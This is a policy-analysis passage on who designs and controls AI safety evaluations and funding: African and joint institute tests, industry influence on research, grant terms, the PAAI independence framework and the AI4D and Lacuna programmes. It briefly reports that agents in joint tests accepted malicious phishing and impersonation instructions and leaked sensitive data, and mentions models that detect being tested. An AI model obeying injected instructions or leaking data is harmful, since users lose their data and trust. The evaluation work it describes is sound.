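Kenya's part in the July test is the best example of local design. Its institute wrote ten fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and built simulated tools for them. Almost all the other tasks came from existing public benchmarks. In February, as Adan and colleagues point out, Kenya's team had annotated Kiswahili answers to prompts written by others. Annotators can notice a bad answer only if somebody has already asked the question. Writing tasks allowed the Kenyans to add risks that they thought the test should cover.

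The ten tasks don't prove that local design finds more failures. The Kiswahili results combine them with the other fraud tasks, so it isn't possible to tell whether they exposed anything that the imported tasks missed. The Kenyan team did observe that the weaker agent was especially likely to accept malicious instructions in impersonation and phishing scenarios, which are the subjects it had chosen to add. Singapore's institute ran the tasks and led the analysis. (The next section considers what that division of control means for independence.)

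A consultant in Nairobi could probably have written the same ten tasks, but the organisers would first have had to realise that their fraud tests were missing something and then find the right person to ask. Hiring works well for gaps a team knows about and less well for problems nobody on the team has thought of, although a good consultant with enough freedom might point those out too.

Some of the evidence favours hiring. Canada's institute supplied the Telugu speaker, so that part of the work didn't need an Indian institute. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* used a translation program and ran its whole test on a consumer computer in about two hours. Outsiders can therefore detect a gap without setting up a laboratory in every country. Fluent speakers matter more when researchers want to know whether the gap is real, why it exists and how much harm it could do.

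Other evidence suggests that one outsider in a large team may have limited influence. Hofstra and colleagues found that other researchers took up underrepresented students' new ideas less often. The same could happen to a newly hired specialist. *The Innovation Recognition Paradox* reports that in larger departments, and where there was a critical mass of women, women's papers were more novel and other researchers used them more.

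A simulation in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) points the same way. Mixing people of different abilities worked best, but when people differed in knowledge, grouping similar people together worked best in the long run because it preserved more variety across the network. By that logic, a team of Kenyan researchers in Nairobi could keep more of its distinctive knowledge than the same people would working separately in ten American laboratories. But this is only a model, and real teams in Nairobi read the same papers and use the same benchmarks as everyone else.

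Local leadership doesn't guarantee local questions. The African research community Masakhane led the design of Uhura, a test of science knowledge and truthfulness, but the test consists of translated English benchmarks. AfroBench, another Masakhane project, covers 64 African languages and adapted many of its tasks from English. Adan and colleagues warn that some of the model failures it appears to show may come from the adaptation. Writing original tasks in 64 languages would have taken far more work, so a funder who wants local tests has to pay for test design as well as local staff.

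A direct experiment would give two teams the same budget and the same model to test. One would be an established laboratory with paid local advisers, and the other a local team that chose its own questions. Independent judges could compare the failures each team found, without knowing which team was which. None of the studies here made that comparison, so the claim that hiring isn't enough is the least certain of the three, though the examples of bad translation make it plausible.

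### Where background matters less

Researchers in different countries agree on many of the problems the field should work on. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists shared priorities for technical research. They include preventing AI-assisted cyberattacks, testing models that can tell when they are being tested, and making openly released models harder to misuse. A mathematician in Accra may do excellent research on one of these problems, but there is no obvious reason to expect different findings because the researcher is in Ghana.

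This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of countries suggests. The organisers sought consensus on technical research, which leaves out many disputes about labour, political power or who benefits from AI. Contributors came largely from developers, governments, universities and civil society groups that already work on AI safety, and people outside these groups might have produced a different list.

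Work that began in the joint tests also found problems with no obvious link to language or region. The July test showed that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was trying to trick them. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes followed this up in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which tested agents on twelve routine tasks, such as the paperwork for a new employee. An agent that sends a password to the wrong person is a danger in any office, so a team in Toronto could have done this useful research as well.

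A researcher's country is also a crude measure of their perspective. *Disentangling the collaboration premium* treats the country of a researcher's institution as a flawed measure. It would count a British economist working in Lagos as Nigerian. Segun and colleagues describe Africa as highly diverse in language, culture, economy and environment. A grant to a computer scientist in Nairobi doesn't provide knowledge of Hausa medical vocabulary or of fraud in rural Mozambique.

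One person also can't represent a whole country or language. The Korean team in the February test used four reviewers, who sometimes disagreed significantly and changed their own minds when they looked at an answer again. Telugu had only one annotator, so the results couldn't show any disagreement between reviewers and looked more certain than they were. A funder who wants to know how a model behaves in Telugu would learn more from several Telugu speakers with different jobs and backgrounds than from one Indian researcher.

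## When does outside support leave researchers independent?

Researchers who depend on a developer for money, computing power or model access can lose some independence even if the company never edits a paper. Studies show that such ties are common and sometimes associated with particular research topics, but they don't show that the ties change what AI safety researchers conclude. Charitable grants remove some of the pressure, although donors also choose topics and some own shares in AI companies. Adan and colleagues argue that researchers also need control over the resources they use to run tests. Their cases illustrate the point well, but their main result follows largely from their definitions.

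### How money can bias honest research

A company can influence research just by choosing whom to pay. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe this as "industrial selection". The company supports scientists whose methods already tend to produce results it likes, and then leaves them alone.

In an invented example, ten groups study whether chatbots harm their users, and each publishes two papers a year. Five groups ask people to give up chatbots for a few weeks, and 10% of their papers find harm. The other five follow people for years, and 60% of their papers find harm. Overall, 7 of the 20 papers published each year (35%) find harm. A company then funds the five groups that run short experiments, which lets each of them publish six papers a year. Now 9 of 40 papers (22.5%) find harm, although no scientist has changed a method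 or hidden a result.

Companies can also fund good research on other causes of the problems their products contribute to. Coca-Cola funded studies of how inactivity contributes to obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that social media companies have similarly supported research on how users behave, such as whether warning labels stop people from sharing false stories, rather than on how the platforms work.

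The choice of significance threshold matters too. When Meta's researchers measured benefits to wellbeing, they counted a result as significant if the probability of getting it by chance was below 0.1. In a collaboration on the 2020 American election, researchers found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The probability of getting such a result by chance was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They treated the effect as not significant, although it would have met the threshold Meta used for wellbeing. The stricter rule may well have been the right one, but then it should have been applied to the benefits as well.

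Fear of losing access is harder to observe. Adan and colleagues cite the researcher Meredith Whittaker's 2021 argument that people who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might endanger their future access. The African-led team behind the Uhura benchmark, for example, tested OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI, and several co-authors worked at the company. The team published independently, and nothing suggests that it softened its findings, but OpenAI could have ended its access.

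The hope of a job could have a similar effect. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which 25% of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. Some of them may have avoided criticising a likely employer, though the figure can't show how many.

The best evidence that funding affects conclusions comes from other fields. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) describes a review of nutrition research in which studies fully funded by industry were about seven times as likely as studies without industry money to report favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. Reviews of drug trials also found that company-funded studies tended to favour the company. AI research may have the same problem, but a nutrition study can't show how large it is.

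Refusing all help from developers would also have drawbacks. Some researchers Bo and colleagues interviewed doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research, but the companies have skilled scientists and data on how millions of people use their products. Outsiders may have to accept a conflict of interest to study that data.

### The tobacco comparison

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares large technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. In 1954 tobacco companies announced they would cooperate with public health researchers and set up a body to fund independent scientists. By 1986 it had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often decided which proposals to fund, and they rejected those that acknowledged smoking was dangerous.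 The programme misled the public, even though the science it funded could be sound.

Abdalla and Abdalla searched the CVs and web pages of 267 computer science professors at four leading universities in the United States and Canada for awards or grants from fourteen technology companies at any point in their careers. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received such money. Of the 33 in this group who had published on AI ethics, 19 (58%) had.

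Of the 83 AI professors with known funding, 48 (also 58%) had received company money, so the data don't suggest that companies favoured ethics researchers over other AI researchers. Funding was unknown for 118 professors. The overall share would be 29% if none of them had taken company money and 73% if all of them had.

Counting past jobs and support during graduate study raised the share to 84% of all professors with known histories and 97% of those who worked on ethics. These broader figures include old internships, so they measure contact with industry more than current dependence on it.

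Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledged that the comparison with tobacco companies was imperfect. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release documents that revealed their intentions, but no equivalent record exists for technology companies. The harm from AI is also less clear than the harm from cigarettes, and many people think that technology companies have benefited society overall. They argued that the incentives could distort universities' work even if the companies did not intend it, and they did not claim that the companies did.

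### What newer studies have measured

Gnewuch and colleagues counted funding by paper instead of by professor, using the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers acknowledging company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022 it averaged 10%, while public and nonprofit funders supported 51% of papers.

This is consistent with the 52% of professors in the earlier study. A study of careers counts a professor who accepted even one company award in twenty years, while a study of papers counts only the papers that acknowledge the award. The figure from Gnewuch and colleagues is also a minimum, because authors may leave funders out, but it includes any corporate funder, not just the "Big Tech" in the paper's title.

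About 12% of papers with company funding reached a high citation threshold, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Companies may choose better projects, or their money may buy computing power that makes the results more useful. Either way, the companies' choices influence the field more than their 10% share suggests.

The most detailed recent evidence concerns social media, where some of the same companies control the data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It used public records to identify authors who, in the previous three to five years, had received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, worked for them or published with their employees. 49% of the papers had at least one author with such a tie, but only 20% of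 all the papers disclosed a tie anywhere in the text. Among the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

Only 21% of individual authors had ties. The share of papers with ties is higher because a paper counts if any of its authors has one. If people with ties were spread at random, about half of all three-author papers would include at least one. The most common tie was having co-written a paper with a company scientist, which is a weaker reason for bias than a salary.

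When the team checked the CVs of journal editors, it also found that its search of public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company funded them. Complete independence may be hard to find among critics of industry too. Two of the four researchers belong to a university centre that has received money and cloud credits from Microsoft, as they disclose.

Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms influence what happens. In mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis, they were about as common as Bak-Coleman and colleagues expected. The overall pattern fits the idea that company funding steers researchers towards studying users, but the team couldn't tell whether companies changed scientists' interests or supported people who already had them. They also didn't test whether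 researchers with ties reached conclusions more favourable to companies on the same question.

Undisclosed links affect policy debates too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises a well-known article on AI policy for not disclosing that five of its seventeen authors had company affiliations. One was a vice president at Meta. Disclosure would have let policymakers see which authors future regulation might affect, although it wouldn't have shown that their arguments were wrong.

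### What the published terms allow

Developers' programmes differ in how much they control. The table compares four of them.

| Programme | Support | Terms that matter most for independence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | More than $5 million for 11 projects in its latest announced group | An industry body that the developers founded now manages the fund |
| Thinking Machines safety grants | Up to $50,000 in credits | Researchers can use the credits only on the company's own platform |
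| OpenAI grants on teenagers and AI | Up to $1 million per project | Company panel selects projects and may see early findings |
| OpenAI support for research on children's safety | $2 million for a research network | Teams control their conclusions, and negative findings will be published |

The AI Safety Fund was originally more independent of developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and charitable donors paid into it, but the separate Meridian Institute managed it. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members are the same four companies, then took over the fund, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The announcement includes no rules on publication.

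The fund chose the 11 projects from more than 100 proposals. The projects cover subjects such as biological threats, cyberattacks and how to monitor AI agents, and none is mainly about bias, labour or energy use. They could still produce findings that embarrass a developer, such as evidence that its model helps with a cyberattack. So there is clearer evidence that the fund narrows what researchers study than that it limits criticism within those subjects.

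Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that releases models for anyone to download, offers researchers credits for Tinker, its platform for adjusting such models. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests topics including how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards and how much harm the model could then do. These questions are awkward for a company that releases its models, and the list is only a guide. But a team that builds its experiments on Tinker depends on one supplier and would have to pay or move its work when the credits run out.

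OpenAI's two programmes offer quite different terms. EconoTimes reported that, for the research network on children's safety, OpenAI said teams would keep control over their conclusions and even negative or inconclusive findings would be published. This commitment is strong on paper, but OpenAI had not named the teams or explained how it would divide the money, so outsiders can't yet check how it works.

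The terms in OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) give the company more influence. A panel of internal experts and advisers picks the projects. It may prefer studies of ChatGPT, and it considers whether a proposal complements OpenAI's own research. Grantees must send a progress update in early 2027, with early findings where appropriate. OpenAI encourages them to publish but does not require it.

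There are good reasons for some of these terms. A preference for ChatGPT could lead to more scrutiny of OpenAI's own product, and early findings could help the company fix a danger sooner. The selection criteria also include a project's ability to produce trustworthy results, whether or not those results favour AI companies. The most important document is the final grant agreement, which OpenAI has not published. Permission to publish means less if the agreement lets the company delay a paper or remove material from it.

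Free credits raise the same problem. Adan and colleagues checked the access programmes that African projects had used, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. None of the commercial programmes disclosed its rules on publication, and researchers had to apply again when their credits ended. The Lacuna Fund, which gives grants for datasets, required open data and public results. Google's charity is among its backers, so corporate money can come with clear publication terms.

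### Limits that recipients set themselves

Researchers can also protect themselves by refusing some of the money. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety and tests models for developers, caps revenue from for-profit developers at 10% of its total. According to its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, it also keeps the right to publish insights that don't reveal confidential information and has turned down contracts that would restrict its rights. A nonprofit under this cap would lose at most a tenth of its income if every developer stopped funding it. Abdalla and Abdalla mention an AI institute in Toronto that received about a third of its money from industry, and losing that much would be much harder to absorb.

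A cap protects the budget but may not protect the researchers' freedom to speak. FAR.AI accepts non-disclosure agreements, so it often can't comment on its tests of unreleased models, although it promises never to sign away its freedom to comment on public ones. It has also received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which both developers and philanthropists support. The cap covers charities that act on behalf of developers, but it isn't clear whether it covers a fund with mixed support.

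The think tank CFG takes a simpler approach and refuses primary funding from governments and corporations. The word "primary" leaves room for smaller contributions.

### Donors who own AI shares

Donors can have a financial interest in AI companies without working for one. If a researcher's findings led to a law that reduced Anthropic's value by 1%, the company's new charitable fund would lose about $740 million. That is more than all the funders in Manifund's table gave to AI safety in 2025. A donor in this position has a reason to prefer research that is less damaging to the company, though they may still behave well.

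Donors who want to limit AI companies' power can still own shares in them. The Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network are among the backers of Humanity AI, a $500 million plan to give people more say over AI. According to ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI*, both took a small stake in Anthropic. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the partners would pool money in a fund managed by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, which could give each donor less direct control over the grants.

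Coefficient Giving wants its funding of AI policy to stay independent of any financial interest in companies that the policy would affect. Manifund reports that Coefficient announced in October 2026 that, by default, it and its main funding partner would keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They donate the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation. The foundation says Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

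This removes the direct gain from those investments, but not every connection. Coefficient Giving is looking for more donors, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) expects the AI boom to bring a surge of new giving. So it has some reason to stay on good terms with people who are getting rich from AI. Personal ties also matter. Coefficient acknowledges in its conflict-of-interest policy that many staff are involved in, or personally close to, organisations and communities that benefit from its grants.

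Astralis instead restricts who can fund it. It takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. No single donor dominates, so a grantee's work depends less on one person's opinions. Astralis still planned to reach about $100 million this year, so these restrictions haven't kept it small. But it can't accept any of the roughly $23 billion in shares that Anthropic's employees have pledged. Its donors could also still own shares in AI companies through ordinary investments.

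### PAAI, step by step

In November 2026, Adan and colleagues proposed a framework called PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence). Under this framework, evaluators are independent if they can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence, have the means to run and repeat tests, and can continue their work over time.

**Power** over an evaluation has two parts. *Design authority* is the power to decide what the evaluation tests, which measures it uses, and how to interpret the results. It includes both setting the rules, such as what counts as harm, and contributing questions or languages within someone else's rules. *Infrastructure authority* is control over the compute, data, money and model access that the evaluation needs. Adan and colleagues treat a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control while the funding lasts, but a company's credits as only partly under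 the evaluator's control, because the company can withdraw them.

**Access** covers which researchers are eligible for these resources, how long their access lasts, whether they can renew it and whether they run the models themselves. **Adequacy** covers whether the resources and methods are good enough for the test's purpose. Even a rigorous test can be poorly suited to the local setting.

**Independence** is the result. For projects that ran evaluations, the scale has four levels:

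- *None*: the African participants have no documented control over what the team tests, how it runs the tests or what it publishes.
- *Minimal*: they contribute content but can't run or continue the evaluation.
- *Partial*: they control design and publication but depend on infrastructure that others can withdraw.
- *High*: they control design, execution and publication, and only a lack of resources limits them.

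Adan and colleagues classify projects by who controls the design and who controls the infrastructure. In "constrained independence", the local team controls the design and at least part of the infrastructure. In "dependent innovation", it controls only the design. In "extractive collaboration", outsiders control the infrastructure and at least some of the design. The joint tests add a fourth category, "execution without design", in which an institute runs tests that others designed.

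The table applies the framework to three African cases.

| | Sunbird AI, Uganda | AfroBench | Kenya's institute, July 2025 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design authority | Sunbird | Masakhane, an African research community | Shared: Kenya wrote ten tasks, Singapore set the scoring |
| Infrastructure authority | Sunbird, through a Hewlett Foundation grant | Outsiders, including Google and OpenAI through credits | Singapore |
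| Access | For the length of the grant | Time-limited credits | Through Singapore, with no documented right to renew |
| Adequacy | Good fit with local conditions | Wide coverage, but many tasks adapted from English | Local tasks, but automated judges unreliable in Kiswahili |
| Independence | High, within its budget | Partial | Minimal |
| Type | Constrained independence | Dependent innovation | Extractive collaboration |

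Sunbird designed its speech-recognition study, trained the models and released them openly. The Hewlett Foundation paid for the chips but had no say in the study's design. AfroBench's team combined 22 existing datasets, published its results independently and kept a public leaderboard. It also made a smaller version that others could run more cheaply. But the team would need more credits to keep testing new models.

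Kenya's institute shows why the framework records credit separately from control. Kenyan staff are co-authors of the report, but Singapore ran their tasks on its own testing platform. The published records do not show that Kenya could have repeated or continued the tests alone. Still, "extractive" seems a harsh word for the partnership, because Kenya added its own tasks and shared the authorship.

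### What the twelve projects had in common

Adan and colleagues used more than 200 sources to select twelve African projects that had enough public documentation to assess. Three researchers classified each project separately, then settled their disagreements. They classified four as extractive collaboration, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence.

Only Sunbird and SAfriSenti were highly independent. SAfriSenti's South African team collected more than 115,000 tweets in five languages to test whether software could recognise the feelings in them. The team used university computers and paid cloud services, and relied on volunteers to label the tweets. It had no specific outside funding, which freed it from any funder's conditions but limited how much it could do.

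Lelapa AI, a South African company, controlled the design of its language model and kept ownership of it, but trained it with free credits from Microsoft. Adan and colleagues rated its independence as partial. IrokoBench, a test in 17 African languages, drew on five short-term sources of support, each with its own application. Having several suppliers could make a team less dependent on any one of them, but this team had no long-term arrangement for computing.

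### Who controlled the joint tests

If African teams lacked control only because their countries had fewer resources, richer participants in shared tests should have had more control. To check this, Adan and colleagues recorded the roles of ten government institutes in three joint testing exercises (November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025). The United States did not take part in the last exercise, so there are 29 records instead of 30. Seven show no role because the report on the first exercise lists only its three leaders. The table summarises the other 22.

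| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| European Union | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

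Every institute that led all or part of an exercise also ran models in it. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running any models. Canada translated and annotated material in Cantonese and Farsi, wrote the analyses for those languages and helped analyse the cybersecurity tests. Kenya's role was similar, but it also designed new tasks.

Canada is a rich country, so national income alone doesn't explain who ran the tests. The institutes may just have divided the work. Japan, for example, jointly led the multilingual part in February and ran its own tests, but in July it only translated, annotated and analysed. That change is no reason to think Japan had lost the ability to run a model. The records don't show whether Canada or Kenya chose its role, and they cover only who controlled the work in one exercise, not what an institute could do at home.

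The classification also exaggerates the link between design and running models, because an institute that ran its own variation of a test could also get credit for design. South Korea received design credit for July mainly because it tested different settings and model sizes. Kenya could not have earned credit that way without running a model.

In July, the automated judges were unreliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. This also fits the pattern of control, since India was not a member and Kenya did not control the judges. Adan and colleagues don't claim that who held control caused the errors. The judge also did poorly in Japanese in February, which counts against that explanation because Japan helped to lead that exercise.

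### The three propositions

Adan and colleagues draw three propositions from these cases. The first is that *access without control can reproduce dependency*. They recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the models, lead at least one part and have the right to publish its own results. This would have let Kenya rerun its fraud tasks and choose how to score them. But results would be harder to compare if each institute used different software or settings, so the coordinators would still need some common rules.

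Adan and colleagues next propose that *project-based funding suits independent evaluation poorly*. All twelve African projects relied on time-limited resources, and none documented a permanent team with its own computing power and a mandate lasting several years. Developers update their models, and a team whose money has run out can't check whether an old problem has returned. None of the African evaluations documents all the minimum conditions in AEF-1, a standard for independent outside testing, but they acknowledge that few academic evaluations anywhere would.

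The last proposition is that *designing evaluation frameworks together is a matter of governance* as well as method. Whoever writes the framework decides what counts as harm. For example, researchers at Qhala, a Kenyan organisation, criticised HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, for neglecting tropical diseases and assuming Western clinical practice. Better translation would not add the missing diseases. The criticism supports giving people in a region a say in the rules, though it doesn't show how much authority they need or who should represent them.

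### Does the framework hold up?

Adan and colleagues' main finding is that independence follows control of infrastructure. They admit that their definitions partly guarantee this, since they define independence to include the ability to run and repeat tests. They argue that the cases still add evidence, because design authority alone never produced more than partial independence. But their scale assigns partial independence to teams that control design and publication while relying on resources that others can withdraw, so a team with design authority alone could not have scored higher.

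Adan and colleagues also treat credits inconsistently. Under the rules, credits give a team partial control of infrastructure, and Lelapa received that rating. But they rated infrastructure as external for AfroBench and Uhura, which also used credits, and for IrokoBench, which combined credits with grants. Lelapa's venture funding gave it some protection, which may explain the difference. With a partial rating, these three benchmarks would move from dependent innovation to constrained independence. That would leave only Qhala's critique and a Rwandan review of published studies in dependent innovation, neither of which involved running a model.

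The evidence is thin in other ways too. Twelve well-documented projects can't represent all African research, and two of them are Kenya's roles in the joint tests, so the African and joint-test evidence partly overlap. All the evidence comes from public documents, so a missing record might mean that Kenya never ran a model, or that it did and nobody recorded it. Private contracts could also contain better or worse terms than the published ones.

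The most doubtful rule treats charitable grants as under the recipient's control, even though donors decide which topics to support and whether to renew. There is some basis for distinguishing grants from company credits, since a foundation usually can't withdraw a grant as easily as a company can cancel credits. But a framework based only on who controls the money during the project would miss how the funder chose the project. The tobacco industry's research body, for example, paid outside scientists after lawyers had filtered out the proposals they disliked.

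Donors can also withdraw support because of what a researcher says. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation after learning that the recipient had made public statements it found objectionable, and its funders declined to pay the rest of the grant. A recommendation may be less binding than a signed grant, and a charity can reasonably refuse to support someone whose statements it finds offensive. Still, researchers who rely on donations may have to consider how donors will react to what they say.

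If a grant gave Sunbird only partial control, SAfriSenti would be the only project left with high independence, and it had no specific outside funding. A fairer test would measure independence separately from resources. Researchers could compare how often teams with grants, credits or their own equipment publish findings that displease their supporters, and how often those teams then lose support.

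## What has been set up for under-resourced regions, and what has it produced?

The largest region-specific programme with a published budget is AI for Development, which Britain and Canada are funding with £63.6 million over five years. Much of that money pays for useful applications of AI rather than research on its risks. In poorer countries, safety donors have mostly supported small fellowships and training groups. A $10 million call for work on "middle powers" names only rich countries and the European Union. These programmes have produced papers, datasets, trained researchers and advice to governments, but nobody appears to have estimated what would have happened without them.

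### AI for Development

AI for Development (AI4D) began in 2020 with CAD 20 million for Africa from Sweden's development agency and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC). According to AI4D's timeline, Britain joined in 2023 and the programme expanded into Asia in 2024. The current phase runs until March 2029. *AI for Development* (2025), a first-year review by Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), puts the British share at £53 million. The whole budget averages £12.7 million a year, or about $17 million, which is roughly 4% of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025.

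IDRC manages the grants. Recipients include laboratories at African public universities, organisations that advise governments, and networks that pass money on to projects they choose in their own regions. According to AI4D, Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation in South Africa, received CA$1,247,800 in the programme's first phase for work on global AI governance and Africa's influence on it. In August 2025, IDRC's *Call for concept notes* (2025) invited proposals to the programme on AI's social and economic effects in Africa.

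Many other projects are closer to "AI for good". A Ghanaian team trained a model to identify mosquito species from the sound of their wings. A Kenyan university built a chatbot about HIV that uses young people's slang, and 500 people tried it. In South Africa, researchers installed 30 air-quality sensors that cost about $100 each. The £63.6 million therefore funds more than safety and social-impact research.

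The table shows some of the first-year results, up to March 2025.

| What FCDO counted | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New policies or regulations that drew on the programme's evidence | 11 | 11 |
| Working papers and conference papers | 10 | 19 |
| Peer-reviewed papers | none set | 2 |
| New or improved datasets | 3 | 6 |
| Dataset downloads | 400 | 513 |
| Graduate students supported | 10 | 19 |
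| AI projects in health | 47 | 57 |
| People the projects reached | 1,100 | 1,100 |

FCDO gave the programme an A+, but several of the targets were easy to beat. Ten students, for example, is a low target for a programme with laboratories in about ten countries. FCDO recommended more realistic targets for later years. It had not yet scored the quality of any of the research. All 513 downloads were of datasets from one Ghanaian laboratory.

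The most impressive result is grantees' involvement in policymaking. FCDO says that they helped to draft the national AI strategies of Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa, as well as the African Union's continental strategy. This shows that governments wanted their advice, but not what the advice changed or whether the same experts would have taken part without the grants.

The number of laboratories is uncertain. FCDO counted twelve in April 2025, but described the ones in Nigeria and Ethiopia as "soon to be established". That autumn, IDRC announced a new laboratory in Cape Town and called it the twelfth.

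### Who will judge whether the policies improved?

FCDO plans to judge AI4D's effect on policy by counting the African and Asian countries that improve their scores on the Global Index on Responsible AI. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation that AI4D funds, produces this index. The Center also runs the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which AI4D pays to help improve African policy, so the Center will be scoring some of the countries it helps.

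The index has some safeguards. More than 150 researchers, recruited through an open call, collected and checked the data for its second edition, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). But even a perfectly fair index couldn't show that AI4D caused an improvement, since many governments are writing AI policies anyway. It would be more useful to compare countries where the programme operates with similar countries where it doesn't.

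FCDO's plan for AI4D also lists the assumption that leadership by local organisations will produce better results. This is close to the knowledge argument for regional funding. The programme relies on that argument, so its results can't test it unless someone compares locally led projects with others.

### Will the British money last?

The £63.6 million is a commitment to 2029, and British aid is shrinking. It will fall by 42% between 2023 and 2027–28, according to *UK aid spending to 2029* (2026), a report by ICAI, Britain's aid watchdog. *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?* (Vota, 2026) found one line for technology in FCDO's spending plans, worth £70 million over three years. FCDO hasn't said whether AI4D will be funded from that line. If it is, Vota estimates the programme would take up roughly half of it.

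AI4D has already lost one partner, the American aid agency USAID, which had agreed to help pay for a project on computing power before the US government restructured the agency. IDRC now lists the *Africa Compute Initiative*, a 36-month, CAD8.4 million project to widen African researchers' access to compute.

### A safety laboratory in Cape Town

AI4D's clearest investment in safety is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance lead together. It is the programme's first laboratory for policy and governance, according to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* (2025). The announcements from IDRC and the British government don't give the hub's budget.

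The Hub is supposed to build tools that detect risks in several African languages, publish open research, and train students and policymakers, according to the UK Government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa*. One project already under way brings together researchers and community organisations to record how AI harms women and girls. A laboratory elsewhere would find this kind of social-impact research hard to do without local partners.

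It is too early to expect many results. The University of Cape Town's *Impact & Outcomes* lists at least six publications, training for at least 20 researchers from seven or more countries, and influence on policy in at least two countries. Because these figures are all minimums, they look like targets rather than a record of what the Hub has done.

The Global Center also works with large technology companies. Its annual report lists Google as its partner on a white paper about cloud policy, a subject in which Google has a commercial interest. Continued public funding for the Hub could make the Global Center less dependent on such partners.

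### Datasets and small research grants

The Lacuna Fund makes dataset grants for poorer countries. Meridian Institute's *Lacuna Fund* reports that the fund has invested over $9 million in 54 countries since 2020, an average of about $170,000 per country. Panels of specialists in machine learning and in subjects such as health and climate advise the fund. Its donors include public agencies and private foundations.

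Lacuna is one of the few programmes here with an outside evaluation. Data Innovators, a South African consultancy, examined its work from 2020 to 2022, according to Lacuna Fund's *Looking Back, Looking Forward* (2023). The consultants drew on evidence from 59 grantees, 48 dataset users, 13 other people and more than 130 documents. They reported better access to funding, stronger skills and new professional contacts.

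About 90% of the people in the evaluation had received money from Lacuna or used its data. They were well placed to describe problems with the process, but the evaluation didn't include a group of rejected applicants, so it can't show how many of the datasets would have existed without Lacuna. It is still better evidence than a count of grants, because it includes people who used the data.

Meridian ran the fund until that organisation began closing down. Four others took over in July 2025, according to the grants directory Granted AI: the African Centre for Technology Studies in Nairobi, Chile's national AI centre, Masakhane, and a research group at the University of Pretoria. They now set the priorities and choose the grantees, which gives regional institutions more power than they have in most of the other programmes. Nobody has yet evaluated whether they choose differently.

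Mozilla's Africa Mradi grants focus more directly on social impact. They fund research led by communities in Southern and Eastern Africa on how AI affects causes such as workers' rights, disability justice and the environment. Mozilla Foundation's *Research Grant* describes the grants' aims but gives no amounts or results.

Other schemes are very small. Research ICT Africa appointed four researchers for three months in 2026, all of whom had to hold or be studying for a PhD at a Southern African university, according to its *RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows* (2026). fundsforNGOs' *Call for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advertised six grants from the Arab Council for the Social Sciences of up to $4,000 each, or at most $24,000 in total, for eight months of research on AI's social, political, educational, ethical or economic effects in the Arab region.

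### Which countries are "middle powers"?

Astralis is unusual among the large safety funders for its interest in Asia, but how much it spends there is unclear. Manifund lists the Singapore AI Safety Hub as a grantee without giving an amount. Astralis distributed more than $30 million to more than 15 grantees in its first 18 months, an average of about $2 million each, but its website gives no totals, let alone a breakdown by region. It doesn't normally accept unsolicited applications, so a group in Jakarta or Manila would usually have to wait for Astralis to approach it.

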